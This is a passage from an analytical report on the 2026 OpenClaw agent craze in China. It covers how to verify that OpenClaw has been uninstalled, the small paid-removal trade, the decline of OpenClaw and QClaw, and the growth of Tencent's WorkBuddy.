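2. Look for the service. On a Mac, the search for "claw" and "molt" should find nothing. On Linux, `systemctl --user status openclaw-gateway` should report that the service could not be found. On Windows, `schtasks /Query /TN "OpenClaw Gateway"` should give an error because the task does not exist.

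3. Look in the home folder for `.openclaw` and any folder whose name begins with `.openclaw-`. These folders are normally hidden on a Mac or Linux, so `ls -a ~` is more reliable than looking through the file window.

4. Restart the computer and try the dashboard's old address, `http://127.0.0.1:18789`. The page should not load. Then send the bot a message from the phone, if it still exists, and make sure that no answer comes.

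5. Check the model provider's usage page the next day. If it shows new requests, either another program is using the account or somebody still has a working key.

The last check is the only one of these that can reveal a stolen key, and it requires no knowledge of the terminal.

### Removing a desktop package

A one-click package is easier to remove because it is an ordinary program, which the user can uninstall from the Windows settings or drag from the Mac's Applications folder to the bin. Neither Tencent nor Zhipu seems to have published a removal procedure for QClaw or AutoClaw as detailed as OpenClaw's, so it is hard to know in advance whether the normal uninstaller also deletes the conversations, the agent's notes and the saved logins.

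People who switched from OpenClaw to a one-click package may also have two agents to remove. AutoClaw, for example, keeps its files separate from OpenClaw's, so deleting it would not remove the copy of OpenClaw that a technician installed in February.

The links to other services may be easier to forget when a package creates them. The shop owner spent much of an afternoon creating her Feishu bot by hand, so she knows it exists and where it is. AutoClaw would have created it in a few minutes, and she might never have learned about Feishu's developer site, where she would still have to go to delete the bot.

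### The trade in removals

The first adverts for paid removal appeared on 10 March. According to *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了*, a seller with a Shanghai internet address charged 199 yuan (about $29) for remote removal and 299 yuan ($44) for a visit, available only in Shanghai. The advert promised to remove the software safely and leave nothing behind. The next day, City News Service described a very similar advert that called 299 yuan a "limited-time special price". On 12 March Cao and Jiang found a Shanghai seller called "mojito lime water" who also charged 299 yuan, and similar services in other major cities.

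All three reports may be about the same seller. Each gives a price of 299 yuan, the Guiyang newspaper and Cao and Jiang both place the seller in Shanghai, and the first two adverts make almost the same promise. The reports are therefore weak evidence that 299 yuan was a normal price across the country. On 23 March, Xinmin Weekly gave a range of 29.9 to 299 yuan, without explaining what the cheapest offers included. For 29.9 yuan, a seller could hardly have done more than send some commands or connect to the computer for a few minutes.

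There is very little evidence that many people bought the service. Cao and Jiang wrote that "mojito lime water" had completed more than ten transactions. Ten visits at 299 yuan each would bring in 2,990 yuan (about $435), or less if some customers chose remote removal. By comparison, Feng Qingyang's installation business reportedly handled 7,000 orders. ForkLog's *Paid Service for Removing OpenClaw Gains Popularity in China* retold the story but changed the number of completed orders to "dozens", which made the business look several times larger without any new information.

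The other evidence of paid removals is no stronger. "Uninstall OpenClaw" was a trending search on Xianyu on 12 March, but the people searching included journalists, curious readers and installers checking competitors' prices. City News Service reported a surge in removal listings, but listings don't show how many sellers found customers. The Guiyang newspaper reported in its headline that some people had already paid 199 yuan, but its article gave only the seller's asking price.

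Free help probably reached far more people than paid removal did. *OpenClaw 卸载不完全?* has about 15,500 views, though not every reader removed the agent and some of the views probably came well after March. ClawHub also offers a free removal skill, *OpenClaw Uninstall Guide*, which tells users that they don't need a paid service. It recommends having the agent start its own removal from a chat message. This involves installing another add-on from a stranger, while the official command does the same job without one.

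People did pay to have OpenClaw removed, but the reports are consistent with a few sellers and perhaps a few hundred customers at most. The trade got so much attention because it made a good joke. Chinese internet users said vendors got to "eat the crayfish twice", by charging to install OpenClaw and then charging to remove it.

### Was it hard to remove?

City News Service called removal cheaper and simpler than installation. Removal was cheaper for home visits, at 299 yuan compared with the usual 500 for installation. But the Shanghai seller's 199 yuan for remote removal was more than many technicians charged for remote installation.

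Removing OpenClaw was simpler than installing it for anyone who had a standard installation and could open a terminal. Running the built-in uninstall command and then `npm rm -g openclaw` took a few minutes. Removal required no new account, API key or Feishu permission. It also usually didn't require connecting to a foreign server, which had been one of the main obstacles to installing OpenClaw in China.

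Removal was harder for people who had paid someone else to install OpenClaw. They often didn't know whether the agent was in Windows or WSL2, how many profiles it had, or which accounts the technician had connected. Free guides could also confuse them. *OpenClaw 卸载不完全?* tells Windows users to open either PowerShell or the older Command Prompt, then use `where openclaw` to find the leftover program and `rm` to delete it. But `where openclaw` works as intended only in Command Prompt, and `rm` only in PowerShell. A programmer would notice this at once, but a beginner would see an error or nothing at all and might well decide to pay for removal.

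For such a person, a visit could be worth 299 yuan if the seller also helped to revoke the keys, delete the bot and cancel the server. The adverts promised only that no files would remain. If a customer paid for that alone, the first technician could still have a working API key. Customers who chose remote removal also gave a second stranger control of the computer, often because they feared what the first had left on it.

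## Whether easier setup kept people using it

By the end of March 2026, a beginner in China could have an agent running within minutes, for free or for about 10 yuan a month. Installation seems to have been the main obstacle for some people, while others got past it and then gave up over something else, such as the cost of tokens or the lack of a suitable task. Office workers took up agents in very large numbers, though mostly not OpenClaw. Many people who had installed an agent out of curiosity apparently lost interest within weeks.

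### The case that people really wanted an agent

People spent a lot of money on agents in March, on computers as well as technicians. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that computer sales on Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for established brands, rose 40% that month as people bought separate machines for their agents. It doesn't say which period it compared March with. A rise over February, the month of the Lunar New Year holiday, would mean much less than a rise over the previous March.

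Some buyers also had specific jobs in mind. Besides the cross-border sellers and media workers who hired technicians, some users had agents answer messages about takeaway orders or translate livestreams. The BBC reported on a seller who managed 200 listings in two minutes. Someone who lists products every day can save that time each day, which makes the cost of setup easy to justify. However, one seller's result doesn't represent everyone's, and speed is no use if the listings contain mistakes.

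Spending on models is better evidence of continued use than spending on installation, because it continues only while an agent is running. In April the newsletter Tech Buzz China Insider argued that demand was real because model revenue and usage were rising sharply at Zhipu and MiniMax. But OpenClaw's heartbeat runs an agent periodically without a prompt, so an agent its owner had forgotten would still have added to the usage.

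### The case that they were afraid of missing out

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist on Asian technology, attributed much of the hype to fear of missing out. In a column that the Taipei Times carried a few weeks into the craze, she argued that the long queues showed how much help ordinary people needed with a tool for technical users. She expected the consumer craze to fade because OpenClaw was too glitchy and awkward, but thought it could still leave China's AI companies with more demand for tokens and more experience of real tasks. She thought the serious money would come from businesses.

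Some of the pressure came from employers. Steinberger told Bloomberg, in a remark quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that people at many Chinese companies might get fired for not using OpenClaw. He was surely generalising, but an employee who believed this would have installed the agent even without a use for it. Sellers added to the pressure, including promoters in 36Kr's report who claimed their computers would pay for themselves.

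What customers did in the months after March is better evidence in this dispute than their payments that month, because frightened customers and those with many refunds to process paid the same 500 yuan.

### Interest in OpenClaw after March

Public interest in OpenClaw fell almost as fast as it had risen. *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) ("Interest in OpenClaw, perhaps the hottest AI product ever, is almost zero"), a July article from the technology site 快科技 (Kuai Keji), shows that Google searches for OpenClaw took off in January, peaked in March and plunged in April. China blocks Google, so the chart mostly reflects other countries. An index of WeChat activity is a better guide to China, and 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026) ("QClaw is closing and the national lobster craze is over") shows that "lobster" also peaked on that index in March and has declined since.

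Programmers also moved on. In *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* ("The father of the lobster is trapped inside it"), 苗 (2026) reports that OpenClaw went from gaining an average of 5,900 GitHub stars a day in February and March to about 800 a week in late August, a fall of about 98%. Hermes Agent, a rival, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. Weekly npm downloads passed 1.5 million in mid-March but had since fallen back to their level before the craze. These figures are worldwide, and the npm count presumably leaves out people in China who used a mirror or a one-click package.

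Interest in OpenClaw collapsed in China just as easy versions became available. 快科技 blames the difficult setup, and says that the desktop app and proper Windows support came too late. That may be true of the original, but it doesn't explain the collapse there, since AutoClaw had run on Windows since 10 March. Difficulty is an even weaker explanation for the programmers who turned to Hermes Agent, because they could install either one. 快科技 also gives a more convincing explanation, that by July Chinese companies had their own agents, which were easier to use and came with a model. People who still wanted an agent therefore had less reason to look for OpenClaw.

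### Does the United States now have more lobsters?

On 1 September the news site Semafor reported that the United States had overtaken China in the number of running copies of OpenClaw. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a Chinese technology outlet, translated in the newsletter ChinAI, that called OpenClaw a "relic of the past" and blamed the high barrier to entry and the cost of tokens. The article gives no figures for either country and doesn't explain who counted the copies or how.

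Earlier counts came from security companies that scan the internet for computers that respond like an OpenClaw gateway.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Censys | United States first, then China and Singapore |
| February | SecurityScorecard | China first, then the United States; peak of 135,000 worldwide |
| Mid-March | SecurityScorecard | 85,000 in China, 48,900 in the United States |
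| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 worldwide, about half on Chinese companies' clouds |

The January ranking is from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, and the February ranking is from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. An American lead in September would have been a return to the January ranking. That ranking may not show where users were, because a scan locates the server rather than its owner. Tencent's first Lighthouse template worked only on servers in Hong Kong and abroad, so scans would have counted some Chinese users under other places.

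These scans also miss most of the products that made setup easier. They can find a gateway only if it accepts connections from the internet. OpenClaw doesn't accept them with the setup wizard's default settings, and QClaw or AutoClaw on a home laptop probably doesn't either. Hosted versions appear only if the host leaves the gateway open to the internet. WorkBuddy and QoderWork never appear, because they don't contain OpenClaw.

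A lower count can be a sign of better security. CyberDesserts (2026) points out in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that an owner who closes port 18789 disappears from the scan while the agent keeps running. In March the Chinese authorities were telling everyone to take their gateways off the public internet. Owners who complied would have looked the same in the scan as people who had stopped using OpenClaw.

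CyberDesserts compares the February peak with the 31 March count and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. That is doubtful, because SecurityScorecard's mid-March figures for China and the United States alone add up to 133,900. Either more than half the instances disappeared in two weeks or, as seems more likely, the two companies count differently. SecurityScorecard also updates its public dashboard every 15 minutes, according to its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, so journalists who check it on different days can report different totals.

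The scan of 31 March found 14,000 instances on Tencent's cloud, far fewer than the 100,000 Lighthouse customers that had been reported three weeks earlier. Neither the scan nor the claim about September distinguishes secured servers from abandoned ones.

### Tencent closed QClaw

Tencent's QClaw had what beginners were supposed to need: one-click installation, an included model and access through WeChat. On 24 September, six months after opening it to the public, Tencent announced that it would shut QClaw down at 00:00 on 24 December. 财联社's *腾讯QClaw，将于12月24日停止运营* (2026) ("Tencent's QClaw to close on 24 December") reports that new registrations, subscriptions and renewals stopped immediately. Existing users can keep using QClaw until it closes and can move their data to WorkBuddy through a link on its website.

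According to 郑's *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营* (2026) ("Tencent responds on QClaw's closure"), a Tencent representative told the newspaper Yicai that the company was closing QClaw because it wanted to pool its resources and offer a better agent service. Users who move get 1,000 credits. The merger had probably been under way for some time, since 凤凰网科技's *腾讯QClaw宣布12月24日停运，即日起停止新用户注册* (2026) ("QClaw announces closure and stops new registrations") mentions reports from July that Tencent was moving QClaw's business and some of its staff into the department that makes WorkBuddy.

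凤凰网 says regular use of QClaw dropped quickly because people tried it, got bored and left it unopened on their computers. This is plausible, but 凤凰网 gives no retention figures to support it.

QClaw's closure doesn't prove that people stopped using it, because heavy use can also make a free agent too expensive to run. An extra user costs an ordinary app almost nothing, but an agent uses tokens for every request. 奇点湃 (2026) argues in *QClaw 停运* ("QClaw shuts down") that an agent's most loyal free users are therefore the most expensive. The team behind Marvis, a third Tencent agent, has admitted that staying completely free in the long run isn't realistic. QClaw was selling subscriptions by September, but most of its users seem to have been on the free version.

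AutoClaw's later history is less clear. Zhipu's revenue from model access was growing in April, but some of it came from developers and companies that had never installed AutoClaw. 凤凰网 claims that the big companies as a group dropped their separate apps for beginners and turned to businesses and developers. The claim fits QClaw, and roughly fits Alibaba's decision to merge QoderWork into a workplace product, but it doesn't show that people had stopped using AutoClaw.

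### WorkBuddy kept growing

Tencent said on its 18 November earnings call that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users. At the latest week's rate, WorkBuddy's revenue would exceed $500 million a year, and its third-quarter revenue was more than five times that of the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上* ("WorkBuddy's annualised revenue passes $500 million"). IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) ("Tencent's third-quarter results") quotes Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, as saying in the results that he believed WorkBuddy had become China's largest AI application by daily token use.

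People also gave WorkBuddy tasks to do. *托举WorkBuddy登顶，腾讯AI高光藏软肋* ("Tencent's AI triumph hides a weakness") (万, 2026) reports 9 billion task requests between the March launch and late October, or roughly 38 million a day. Even if WorkBuddy had had 10 million daily users from the start, that would be nearly four requests per user each day.

Tencent reports 100 trillion tokens a day, an average of 10 million per user, which is about 190 times what the refund spreadsheet needed. Yet the revenue averages just under 1 yuan per user per day. A fairly small group of heavy users probably accounts for most of the tokens and money. 万 mentions one who spends 40,000 yuan a month. The typical user may do a few small jobs a day on free credits or an employer's account.

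Three minutes before Tencent's call began, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work, its own office agent, had passed 8 million daily users and 2 billion yuan (about $290 million) in annualised revenue from business customers. 降噪NoNoise (2026) warns in *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* ("Tencent can't have only WorkBuddy") that the two companies may count differently, and the timing suggests that ByteDance chose its numbers to compete with Tencent's. But even if both companies' figures are overstated, they are far larger than every count of OpenClaw in China.

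The use of agents in China grew while interest in OpenClaw collapsed. Some accounts obscure this by treating Tencent's WorkBuddy as a form of OpenClaw, which would make OpenClaw seem more popular than ever. 凤凰网 lists WorkBuddy among the agents built on OpenClaw, but *腾讯AI赛马* ("Tencent's AI horse race"; 听雨, 2026) traces it to Tencent's own coding tool, CodeBuddy, as earlier reports did.

### Why one easy product lasted and another didn't

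万 attributes much of WorkBuddy's success to its ease of use, and Tencent marketed it in March as a lobster that needed no deployment. Simple installation may have been necessary for that success, but it can't explain the difference between WorkBuddy and QClaw, which also came from Tencent and was just as easy to set up.

A likelier reason is that WorkBuddy started with people who already had work for it. 听雨 says its creator, Wang Shengjie, noticed non-programmers at Tencent's research institute using CodeBuddy to search for papers and analyse documents, although its interface was meant for developers. He and a few colleagues built the first version of WorkBuddy over a weekend in January. QClaw, by contrast, gave people an OpenClaw agent they could reach from WeChat, but they had to work out what to use it for. Other differences could also explain the result, because Tencent later put far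 more effort into WorkBuddy and launched a business edition in June. Some of its growth must come from employers who chose it for their staff.

Employers also remove several obstacles that a one-click installer can't. They pay for the tokens, decide which tasks are worth automating and usually have someone who can fix faults. Individual users have to do all of this themselves.

Reliability was probably the worst problem for home users. 凤凰网 reported that agents handled fixed, repetitive jobs well but often failed when a web page or document changed its layout, and that many users spent longer adjusting the agent than the job would have taken by hand. If the refund spreadsheet saved the shop owner 20 minutes a week, one three-hour repair, like the ones A-Cong had to do on his own agent, would use up nine weeks of saved time. By early April, Global Voices had reported that many non-technical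 users found agents too slow, too difficult and too expensive.

For those users, installation had been the first obstacle but not the largest. Easier setup may even have led them to give up the agent sooner, since people who only had to click "Install" had less reason to persist than people who had spent an afternoon and 500 yuan on setup.

### What became of the installers

There is no good evidence that the packages put the technicians out of business. The timing fits, because free packages appeared the same week the trade peaked. The firm that spent more than 10,000 yuan shortly before Feishu offered the same thing for 9.9 yuan would probably not have hired an installer again. But the craze was also fading, and fewer people would have wanted a home visit even if Tencent and Zhipu had released nothing. Separating the two causes would require monthly installation orders after March, but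 the published figures, including Feng Qingyang's 7,000 orders, are totals from the boom.

The installers' later history is just as poorly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions that some people had quit full-time jobs to install OpenClaw, but doesn't say what happened to them. Thorbecke wrote that the trade had moved on to removing the agent and cleaning up after it, for example by recovering files it had deleted by accident. Paid removal was probably too small a business to support many installers. Recovering files would have suited the computer repair firms that had become middlemen in March, since it was much closer to their old work.
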